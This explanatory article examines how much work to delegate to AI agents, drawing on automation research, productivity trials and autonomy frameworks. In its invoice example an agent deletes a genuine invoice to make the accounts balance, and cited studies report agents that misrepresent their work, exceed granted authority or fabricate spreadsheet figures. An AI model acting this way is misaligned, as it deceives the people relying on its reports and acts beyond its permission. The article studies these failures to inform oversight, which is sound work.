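# Human-in-the-loop or full delegation: how much of a task to hand to an AI agent

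## What handing a task to an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a software system that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, such as editing files, running code or sending messages. It is built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The model reads an instruction, picks an action, reads the result and picks the next action, repeating this until it treats the task as done or hits a limit. An agent can thus do the work that a chatbot's answer would leave to the person.

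Anyone who gives work to an AI agent also decides, often without much thought, how much of the work to keep. They can do the task themselves and take suggestions from the agent, state a goal and collect the result, or choose something in between. "Human in the loop" usually means that a person must act or decide before the work can continue or be used. "Full delegation" means that the agent goes from goal to result with no human input along the way. The two overlap a little, since a required check of the finished result also puts a person in the loop.

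A person who hands a task to an AI agent hands over decisions as well as work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) point out in *Babysitting AI Agents* that people delegate in short, vague sentences, such as a request to fix a piece of code. The agent then has to interpret the request, plan the work, choose each action and decide how to report what it did, and the person may never learn that there were choices to make.

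### One task, five arrangements

Suppose an analyst at a mid-sized company has to reconcile about 400 supplier invoices from November. Each should match an order, a delivery record and, if the company has paid, a line in the bank statement. One supplier delivered the same order of printer toner twice that month and sent two invoices for the same amount. The company has paid the first. The second is genuine and unpaid, but it looks like a duplicate, and deleting it would make the supplier's account match the bank statement exactly.

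The analyst sets the goal however she works. The rest of the job can fall to her or to the agent:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the method | Who acts | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alongside | Analyst, with suggestions from the AI | Analyst | Analyst, as she goes |
| Step approval | Agent, though the analyst can refuse a step | Agent, once it has permission | Analyst, before each action |
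| Plan approval | Agent proposes; analyst accepts or changes | Agent | Analyst, on the plan |
| Supervision by exception | Agent | Agent | Analyst, when something looks wrong |
| Full delegation | Agent | Agent | Analyst, at the end, if she makes a final review; otherwise no person |

When the analyst works alongside the AI, she controls the spreadsheet herself. She asks the AI for a formula that matches invoice numbers to payments, and perhaps for a list of likely duplicates. The two toner invoices are on that list, but she keeps both because she opened the delivery records an hour earlier and remembers two deliveries. The work takes her most of two days.

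Under step approval, the agent does the matching and asks permission before each action, or only before certain kinds of action. She receives the request to delete row 212 among several dozen others. She can stop the deletion before it happens if she is still reading the requests by then and if deleting a row requires permission. If she set the agent to ask only before it sends an email or a payment, it deletes the row without asking.

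With plan approval, she reads a page of proposed steps before the agent does anything. She accepts the line "remove duplicate invoices" because it sounds sensible. If she had asked how the agent would recognize a duplicate, she could have corrected the rule once and protected every pair of similar invoices in the file. Reviewing a plan gives a lot of control for a few minutes' reading, but only over what the plan states.

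Under supervision by exception, the agent works without asking while she watches its log and steps in if something looks wrong. The log looks fine to her because the number of mismatches falls steadily towards zero, but part of that fall comes from the agent deleting genuine invoices.

Under full delegation, she gives the instruction, does something else, and comes back to a clean file and a short summary listing three duplicates removed and no outstanding differences. In a final review, she finds the error if she opens those three cases but misses it if she only checks the totals. Without a review, the file goes to the accounts department, and the supplier discovers the mistake in January.

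### Speed, errors and understanding

The toner invoice is a silent defect, an error that no failed test or warning reveals. The detection rate is the share of such errors that a person finds, and raising it takes time. The analyst could bring it close to 100% by comparing all 400 entries with the original documents, but then she would do most of the reconciliation herself and the agent would save her little time. If she checks a sample of 40, she keeps most of the time saved but will probably miss a single bad row.

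She can also lose her own grasp of the work, and that loss is harder to notice. If the finance manager asks in December why the toner account looks low, an analyst who matched the invoices by hand can answer from memory, but one who accepted a finished file has to reconstruct what happened, mainly from the agent's summary. Over time, her judgement may suffer too. She knows that a 30% drop in freight costs is odd because she has seen many ordinary months while doing reconciliations.

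So working faster today can make her less likely to catch an error next month. Improving error detection can also reduce her understanding, at least in principle, because when she reviews forty permission requests, she sees forty separate actions but not how they fit together.

### What research on older automation predicted

Engineers and psychologists faced this problem decades ago in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. The designers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that nobody has thought much about. Operators must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

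Bainbridge doubted that people could monitor automated systems effectively. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Her deeper objection was that even an operator who never got bored could not check in real time that a computer was following its rules if it weighed more factors, faster, than he could. A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks him to confirm that it is making them well. He can only judge whether the outcome seems acceptable, much as the analyst reading a summary does.

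Taking over was no easier. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Operators who have been monitoring an automatic plant have to act without that feel and with skills that have faded from disuse, when something unusual has gone wrong and the job demands more skill than average. Staying fully involved didn't always solve the problem either. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance got worse with computer aid, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

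Some of her advice applies to agents almost unchanged. If a person must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even where that is technically less efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that keeps correcting for a fault can hide it until nobody can recover. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot failed too. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control close to the ocean. An agent that makes the books balance by deleting an invoice hides its fault in much the same way.

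Later researchers named one part of this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It can cause an error of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, or an error of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. The analyst makes an error of omission if she ignores an odd balance because the agent flagged nothing. She makes an error of commission if she deletes the toner invoice herself on the agent's recommendation, with the second delivery record open in front of her.

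### Levels of automation

Automation is a matter of degree, so a company has more than two options to weigh. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation. The levels differ in whether the human or the computer gets the options, selects one, approves it and starts it, and in what the computer tells the human. Low on the scale, the computer offers a set of options. Higher up, it acts unless the human vetoes, and at the top it decides and acts alone. Step approval and supervision by exception are recognizably derived from this scale.

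A single ladder, however, assigns one level of automation to the whole task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. For example, an agent might gather and match all the invoices unaided but leave every decision about a mismatch to the analyst. They separated the stages because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and the changes depend on which stage the machine takes over.

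### The out-of-the-loop experiments

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) tested whether people who hand over decisions perform badly when they have to take over again. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The level of automation varied in steps from no help, through recommendations and decisions that the person could approve or veto, to full automation. Then the expert system failed and participants had to decide alone.

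Participants decided more slowly after working under automation, and the delay was associated with lower situation awareness, which Endsley defines as perceiving what is going on, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. They had still taken in the basic facts but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant for the decision. Levels of automation that left the person some control did less damage than full automation. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of comprehension mainly to the shift from active to passive processing of information. This explanation is more worrying than inattention, because telling people to pay more attention would not fix the problem.

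This can happen to experienced people, as in the 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, which Endsley (2000) describes in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. The crew of a Boeing 757 accepted a late change of runway and entered "R" into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a different beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The crew took more than a minute to notice, then spent several minutes working out what the automation had done while the aircraft kept descending. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how near the terrain was.

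Kaber and Endsley looked for a level of automation that would avoid the problem. They divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and gave each function to the human, the computer or both, in ten combinations. Thirty university students then tried to eliminate colored boxes moving towards the center of a screen, in four ten-minute trials. In two of the trials, control reverted to the student three times, for a minute each time. Students dealt with the most boxes when they set the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate strategies, but they overlooked the most boxes under fully manual control.

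However, Endsley, summarizing research on the same ten levels, reports that people recovered most slowly from a failure when they had been able to queue up tasks in advance. Queuing tasks and letting them run is quite close to what a person does after approving an agent's plan.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

Individual experiments of this sort disagree, so Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 of them, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Because few of the original papers reported effect sizes, the team ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 (more automation always goes with worse results) to +1 (more automation always goes with better results).

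Routine performance improved with more automation as long as the automation worked, with an average tau of +0.51 across 16 experiments. When the automation broke down completely and people had to resume the task by hand, performance was worse the more automation they had been using, with an average of −0.34 across nine experiments. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.29 across 11 experiments, though four of those found no effect and two found the opposite.

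The drawbacks seemed to concentrate where automation shifted from analyzing information to selecting the action. In the six experiments that tested this shift, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual work. The second average deserves less weight than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work. Onnasch and colleagues also found no intermediate level of automation that gives the benefits without the drawbacks, and each increase seemed to add some risk. They advise that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions when it matters that they can take over.

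Researchers disagree about how far this result applies to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data of this kind can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, and that the behavior of complex ones is essentially unpredictable. Their doubt has some support, because the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. It seems fair to take the direction of the result seriously but to be wary of applying the numbers to an accounts department.

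### How AI agents differ

The older systems worked within fixed limits. An autopilot holds a heading, and a plant controller keeps a temperature inside a band. Mittal and colleagues contrast such predefined workflows with agents, which act on loose instructions across an open-ended range of tasks. This makes the checker's job harder because, as Bainbridge noted, a monitor needs to know what correct behavior would look like. A control-room display can at least show the target value beside the actual one. The analyst has no such display, and unless she has said what counts as a duplicate, she has no stated rule for checking the deletion of row 212.

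An agent also writes the account of its own work, and it can report that everything is in order when it isn't. Mittal and colleagues identified 23 kinds of failure in 163,487 Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026, including misrepresenting what the agent did, exceeding the authority the user gave, and continuing to run without making progress. They found a failure in 4,367 of the posts. That share is a poor guide to how often agents fail, because Reddit users may not be typical of people who use agents and may be more likely to write about an unusual or frustrating experience than a routine one.

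The same team then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, who rated the most severe failures as also the hardest to notice. Users who had experienced a given failure thought it was easier to spot than did users who only found it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but it's also possible that some people overlooked a failure and so reported never having had it.

Some differences favor agents. Unlike a pilot in mid-air, the analyst can usually pause the agent to think, keep a copy of the original file and spend an afternoon on one supplier. Bainbridge recommended shutting down a process when that is simple and cheap. This works for a spreadsheet, but not for a payment or an email that has already gone out.

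Agents also fail differently from the automation in earlier studies, which limits what those studies' results can show. In the return-to-manual measurements, the automation broke down and people had to take over the task. An agent that gets an invoice wrong usually carries on and delivers a finished file, so the analyst has to notice the error before she can take over. Newer experiments on AI-assisted work therefore count the errors that reviewers miss.

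## Working out how much time handing over saves

Explaining a job to an agent and noticing its errors both take time, which reduces the time the agent saves. An agent that does two hours of work in ten minutes therefore saves less than 110 minutes, and in some experiments people with AI finished no sooner than people without it.

### Adding up the minutes

Suppose the analyst hands the account of one large supplier to the agent. Doing it by hand would take her 120 minutes (T), and so would redoing it if the agent got it wrong. Writing the instructions takes her 10 minutes (b), and the agent gets the account right with probability p, here 0.8. L is the loss from an error that nobody catches at first, which she can also measure in minutes, as the time that she, the accounts department and the supplier later spend sorting it out.

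If she uses the result unchecked, she always pays for the briefing, and one time in five she pays for an error as well:

cost without review = b + (1 − p)L

A final review takes r, here 20 minutes, whether or not there is anything to find. When the agent has failed, she notices with probability d, the detection rate, and redoes the account. Otherwise the error gets past her and costs L after all:

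cost with review = b + r + (1 − p)[dT + (1 − d)L]

The briefing appears in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves a break-even rule. Review pays when

r < (1 − p) · d · (L − T)

The right-hand side is the chance of an error, times the chance that she finds it, times what she gains by finding it. She gains L − T rather than L because she still has to do the account by hand once she knows it is wrong. If the loss from an error (L) is less than the time it takes to redo the account (T), no review is worth doing, however quick.

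The table below shows the times in minutes for a detection rate of 0.5. The last column assumes that she makes no mistakes of her own.

| Cost of a missed error (L) | Hand over, no review | Hand over, with review | Do it by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 70 | 72 | 120 |
| 600 | 130 | 102 | 120 |
| 900 | 190 | 132 | 120 |

At 300 minutes, the review takes her two minutes more than it saves. At 600, it saves her 28 minutes and makes the agent worth using, since handing over without a review would be slower than doing the account herself. Below 320 minutes she does best to use the result unchecked, between 320 and 780 to review it, and above 780 to do the work by hand.

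The middle range depends heavily on how many of the agent's failures she catches. If she catches only a quarter, the range runs only from 520 to 560 minutes, and reviewing is hardly ever the best choice. Raising the agent's reliability, p, from 0.8 to 0.95 moves the point at which a review becomes worthwhile from 320 minutes to 920. So a better agent can make it reasonable to check less, unless the errors that remain are worse.

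### What the formula leaves out

She may also reject correct work. If she wrongly redoes a tenth of the correct accounts, this adds almost 10 minutes to the average time reviewing takes, and an error then has to waste 416 minutes, rather than 320, before reviewing saves time.

The formula also leaves out learning. After a few suppliers she will probably write better instructions and know where the agent tends to make mistakes, so b and r should fall. But doing an account by hand teaches her something about the supplier, which the formula doesn't count.

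It also treats r and d as separate numbers, although a longer review usually finds more. At L = 600, each extra ten percentage points of detection is worth 9.6 minutes, so she should keep reading as long as about ten more minutes raises her detection rate by that much. She probably doesn't know her detection rate that precisely, but the calculation gives her some idea of whether a second look is worth five minutes or an hour.

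L is the hardest number to estimate. Because it is an average, it can hide a small chance of something ruinous. The loss also often falls on somebody else. The supplier who discovers a deleted invoice in January bears part of L, while the analyst bears all of r, so the option that is best for her can be bad for everyone together.

### OpenAI's version of the sum

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar calculation for a wide range of office work. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, created by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, experts estimated that doing the job by hand took 404 minutes on average. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes.

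The calculation assumes that an expert lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's running time, R the review, H the time by hand, and w the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work to a human expert's. This is the formula above with w as the success rate, no briefing and a reviewer who catches everything, so the cost of a missed error disappears.

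GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, produced its results about 90 times faster than the experts, but including the time for review and rework reduced the speed-up to 1.12 times. For the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of comparisons, the figure was 0.87, so trying the model first would have taken an expert longer than doing the task by hand. A review takes 27% as long as doing the task by hand, so a model has to win slightly more than 27% of comparisons before trying it saves time.

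Some of the assumptions tend to understate the time saved. When other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's, and acceptable work doesn't need redoing. The reviewers were also seeing each task for the first time, and someone checking work they had commissioned might well be quicker.

Other assumptions make the estimated savings look larger. The instructions contained everything the model needed, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. Graders judged about 3% of the comparisons GPT-5 lost to be catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation omits the cost of such mistakes.

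Models have improved a lot since then, and a higher win rate raises the speed-up. But if each result still took 109 minutes to review, even a model that won every time would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster.

### METR's trials with programmers

These calculations need numbers that people rarely measure. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that timed real work with and without AI. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial with sixteen developers, who listed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

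Developers in one trial took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%.

The trial compared working with AI available to working without it, so it didn't measure full delegation. Developers could give a job to the agent, ask for a snippet or ignore the tool. According to *Study finds AI tools made open source software developers 19 percent slower* (2025), a summary of the trial, screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less time writing code, testing it and looking things up. Prompting, waiting for output, reviewing it and periods of no on-screen activity together took more time than this saved. Developers accepted less than 44% of the generated code without changes.

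The mistaken impression may matter more than the slowdown, because the slowdown was measured with models from early 2025. Anyone who fills in the formula from memory could make the same mistake. Timing a few similar tasks, some with the agent and some without, would be a better guide than how fast the work felt.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 newcomers, they took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

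METR believes the true savings were larger than it measured, because developers who expected a lot from AI avoided the experiment. Some refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back certain tasks, and one described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also found it hard to say how long the original task had taken.

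The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the published data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. A deliberately generous allowance for the tasks and developers missing because of this selection raised the overall figure to about 20%. However, the allowance extrapolates from tasks that developers did submit, so it is a poor guide to the jobs they kept out that would take two hours with AI instead of 20.

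### Taking a step or taking the task

METR's trials don't separate developers who ask AI for a snippet from those who hand over the whole job. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) come closer in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work*. They recorded 48 freelancers working on 16 tasks, including data analysis, writing and design, and let them use any software. Freelancers who used AI for one step, such as collecting design ideas, worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Freelancers who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, because much of their work became reviewing and debugging.

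People often quote this pair of numbers, and it fits the formula, but it comes from very few recordings. Only 24.5% of the freelancers' recordings involved AI, and in three quarters of those the freelancers used it for single steps. That leaves about nine recordings of AI assistance and about three of automation. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suspect that those who automated a whole task tended to know less about that kind of work, so they might have been slow anyway.

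The same team also had agents do the tasks alone. Where both a person and an agent succeeded, the agent took 88.3% less time. But the agents succeeded far less often, and some hid their failures. One agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. Errors like that make a slow review necessary, because the reviewer has to check the amounts against the bills.

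### Whose time counts

In *Code with Me or for Me*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared an agent with a copilot, an assistant that completes code and answers questions while the person programs. In April and May 2025, 20 people, mostly students, worked on programming problems for 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All of them used Copilot regularly, but none had used a coding agent before.

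The students solved 60% of the problems with the agent and 25% with the copilot. The researchers had picked problems that existing agents had not solved alone, so the students' guidance probably contributed to the agent's result. A correct solution took 25.1 minutes with the copilot and 12.5 minutes of the student's own time with the agent. However, students tended to feel they understood the copilot's output better.

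The average rises to 27.9 minutes, though, if it includes the time the agent was running. So whether the agent saves time depends on what the student does while it works. A student who can turn to another job saves about half the time, but one who just sits and waits, as one participant complained of doing, saves none.

*Delegating or Doing* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, November 2026) found a similar split between effort and speed in much smaller tasks. In the study, 73 undergraduates did 16 chores in a web application, such as editing a post or deleting a user. Some had only the ordinary pages, some also had a chat assistant built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the rest were told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

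Students told to rely on the assistant clicked 5.7 times per task on average, against 10 for those without it. But they took 46.6 seconds and the others 48.2, a difference well within chance. When a task lasts less than a minute, typing a request and reading the reply can easily take as long as doing the task. Some students also hardly used the assistant even when told to, so the trial is a better test of having an assistant available than of delegating everything.

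### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how T compares with b + r. METR's developers knew their projects well, so they could do a job quickly by hand, and the projects' strict standards meant they had to check the AI's work closely. Chen's students were working in code they had never seen. They could be unable to solve a problem that might take the code's regular maintainer half an hour, and in that case even a long conversation with an agent was worth it.

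*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) reports a trial at Microsoft in which conditions favored the agent. In the trial, 162 identity administrators, who manage sign-in access to an organization's systems, did four tasks such as merging overlapping access rules. A randomly chosen half received suggestions from an agent. They needed 43% less time than the other half to reach the same accuracy, and their overall scores were 48% higher. Administrators who correctly identified the rules to merge took 13 minutes with the agent and 33 without it.

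Here the agent had already searched the rules and prepared suggestions, so the administrators spent almost no time briefing it and had something specific to check. Microsoft was testing its own product on the tasks it had built the product for, in a simulated small organization, so the size of the gain may not carry over to messier work. On the hardest task, finding security rules that the organization lacked, the agent raised the average score from 0.15 to only 0.46 out of 1.

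The studies also measure different things. METR's first trial counted the developer's working time on each job, Chen and colleagues counted the user's attention and the agent's running time separately, and Bono and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. The models tested are also old, so a gain or loss measured with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence of an agent's success rate in December 2026. It is better evidence of what a person has to do around the agent, because briefing and review don't disappear when the model improves.

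Trials with newer models are hard to run now that many people won't work without AI, and much of the recent evidence is indirect. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked how much AI had raised the value of respondents' work, and they estimated 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they remembered how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial had been.

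Counts of code are precise, but it is unclear what they measure. Kwa (2026), writing at METR in July, considers a report from Anthropic that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Kwa's models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output if the new code is as good and as compact as the old. That is a big assumption, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

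### Running several agents at once

While an agent works, its user can start another. Researchers who study how people control groups of robots call the number that one person can keep busy the fan-out. For agents the formula is

fan-out = (time an agent runs alone + time it needs from the person) / time it needs from the person

If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, each cycle takes 25 minutes, so one person can supervise five agents. If it needs 15 minutes of attention, the cycle takes 35 minutes and one person can supervise only about two. The averages in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 12.5 minutes of attention out of a total of 27.9, also give about two.

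These are upper limits because they hold only if the agents never need attention at the same time. A person with five agents that each need 5 minutes in every 25 has no spare time, so when two agents stop at once, one has to wait and the person can't catch up later. Switching between agents also takes time. If the analyst needs 3 minutes to remember what an agent was doing before she can answer it, each interaction takes 8 minutes instead of 5, and the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.5.

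A high fan-out also doesn't guarantee a lot of finished work. In the supplier example, the analyst spends 10 minutes per account on briefing, 20 on review and an average of 12 on redoing work she finds to be wrong. At 42 minutes per account, she can finish at most ten in a seven-hour day, no matter how many agents she runs, compared with three or four by hand. A slower agent would increase her fan-out because it runs alone for longer, but she would still finish at most ten. With the numbers assumed here, one of those ten would contain an error she had missed.

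To look for the effect of parallel agents, METR analyzed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each successful piece of work without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time the staff member spent gave a time savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

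The person with the highest figure ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once on active days, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. People who ran more agents in parallel tended to save more time, but a group of seven is too small to show that one caused the other. Two or three agents at once seem too few to explain a factor of 13 by themselves.

METR treats the figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because people do things with an agent that they would otherwise have skipped. In one sample of eight code contributions, the staff member would have skipped work that made up about 47% of the estimated time. The model that judged the transcripts also usually gave longer times than humans did, and METR had only 34 human estimates to compare it with. Finally, the method counts a person as working only in ten-minute periods in which they typed a message, so it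 can miss the long stretches of silent reading that a careful review may involve.

The overall gain also depends on how much of the day is sped up. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings is 2.5 times as productive overall.

Epoch AI, a research group, applied a version of the method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of their working days contained work estimated to take an engineer without AI more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody can do that much by hand in a day, so if the estimates are roughly right, AI must have changed what these people produce. But Epoch AI calls the estimates an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built it differently.

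### Tired reviewers and longer queues

Running more agents means making more decisions per hour, which affects people differently. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a study from November, 31% of technical staff who used agents said the agents increased their mental load, while 51% said they reduced it. Reported mental load was almost unrelated to how many hours people thought they had saved (a correlation of 0.11). One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." About 18% mentioned the time spent verifying output, which occasionally exceeded the time saved.

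The survey's question about hours left out the time people spend on material their colleagues produced with AI. This can be a large omission in a company, because the person who saves the time is often not the one who does the review. In software, for example, a developer usually submits a finished change as a pull request, which a colleague checks before it joins the shared code.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied these requests at more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that after companies introduced coding agents, the amount of code rose by 30% and the number of requests by 23%. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often. The average time from submitting a request to merging it grew from 7.03 to 10.48 days, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing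 new code*. The rate at which teams completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that the gains also narrowed between writing code and releasing it, among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of saved code changes by 180%, but projects rose by 50% and software releases by only 30%. They attribute this to the steps where AI can't easily replace people, which limit the speed of the whole process.

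A company can shorten the queue by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized software company whose technology chief called in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that target after ten months. The paper compares developers with colleagues in the same months and estimates the gain from a developer's own use of AI at 1.46 times, which is less than double partly because output was rising across the whole company anyway.

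The number of requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the checking.

This could be sensible under the break-even rule if the agents make few mistakes or their mistakes do little harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so a flat rate can't show how many defects went unnoticed while fewer people were checking.

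## Deciding which tasks to hand over and where to keep a person

The break-even rule requires the agent's success rate, the reviewer's detection rate and the cost of a missed error. For a kind of job that nobody has handed over before, all three are guesses. Some questions about the task are easier to answer in advance, and they also help decide at which point in the job a person should stay involved, which the rule doesn't cover.

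### Questions to ask of a task

The most important factor is probably whether the analyst can easily check the result in a way that would expose the errors she cares about. A quick check of the toner invoice's totals wouldn't expose them.

How much to hand over depends partly on whether a person can undo what the agent does. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. But being able to undo an action only helps once somebody notices the problem. If an agent deletes the row for a toner payment, the row could sit in a backup all through December while the supplier goes unpaid.

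People can easily confuse how hard a task is with how much harm an error could do. Changing a supplier's bank details is a trivial edit, but a mistake can send €40,000 to a stranger. Anyone deciding whether to delegate a task should consider the worst plausible error as well as the usual one.

She should also ask whether she will have to explain the work or build on it later. If December's reconciliation starts from November's file, for example, she will need to know how the agent produced that file, and finding out will use up some of the time she saved by delegating.

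The last question is whether she wants to do the task herself. Some work is satisfying, and some, such as a note to a retiring colleague, loses its point if a machine does it. Wanting to be rid of a job is also a fair reason to hand it over.

Three jobs from the analyst's month show how the answers can differ:

| | Rename 400 scanned invoices | Email 30 suppliers about disputed invoices | Explain to the board why costs rose |
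|---|---|---|---|
| Can she check it cheaply? | Yes, against the invoice register | Yes, in a minute or two per email | No, testing the reasons means redoing the analysis |
| Can she undo it? | Yes, if she keeps the old names | No | Not once the board has acted |
| How bad is an error? | A file is hard to find | A supplier stops deliveries | The board cuts the wrong budget |
| Must she explain or extend it? | No | A little, when suppliers reply | Yes, in the meeting |
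| Does she want to do it? | No | No | Yes |
| Reasonable arrangement | Full delegation with a quick final review | Step approval, for sending only | Working alongside |

The agent can do nearly all the work on the supplier emails, but the analyst needs to read the 30 emails just before it sends them. Reading them afterwards would take her just as long and wouldn't prevent any mistakes.

Tomašev and colleagues have a longer list of eleven task characteristics, including how much success depends on taste. Someone who wants a logo has to keep giving feedback, because no test can measure whether they will like it. They also describe a threshold below which a task is so short, certain and unimportant that arranging and checking the work takes more effort than the work is worth. The undergraduates' chores in a web application, which took less than a minute each, were probably close to that threshold.

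### How much autonomy to allow

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) against full autonomy, whatever the task. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model produces text and has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes new code and runs it.

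Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each level of autonomy, because the user gives up more control. Language models can produce false statements that look correct. In a system that only calls tools, such an error may lead to the wrong tool. Over many steps, one error leads to another, and when the model can run any code it writes, nothing limits what the error can affect. An outsider who hijacks the agent gains the same freedom and could use it to extract confidential data. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy also makes agents more helpful, but they favor semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some control.

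The paper bases its position on product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and earlier research, and doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level. A coding agent that runs its own code inside a locked folder belongs at the top of the paper's scale, but the paper only opposes building systems that can run code "beyond predefined constraints". Its position therefore seems compatible with fully delegating the renaming of 400 files to an agent that can't reach anything else.

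Anthropic, which sells agents, concludes from usage data in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of its case is METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a human nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate, although Anthropic cautions that this isn't directly comparable with how long agents run in practice. A 50% success rate is also a weak reason to stop checking an agent's work. Such an agent is useful where the user can quickly tell a success from a failure, and risky elsewhere.

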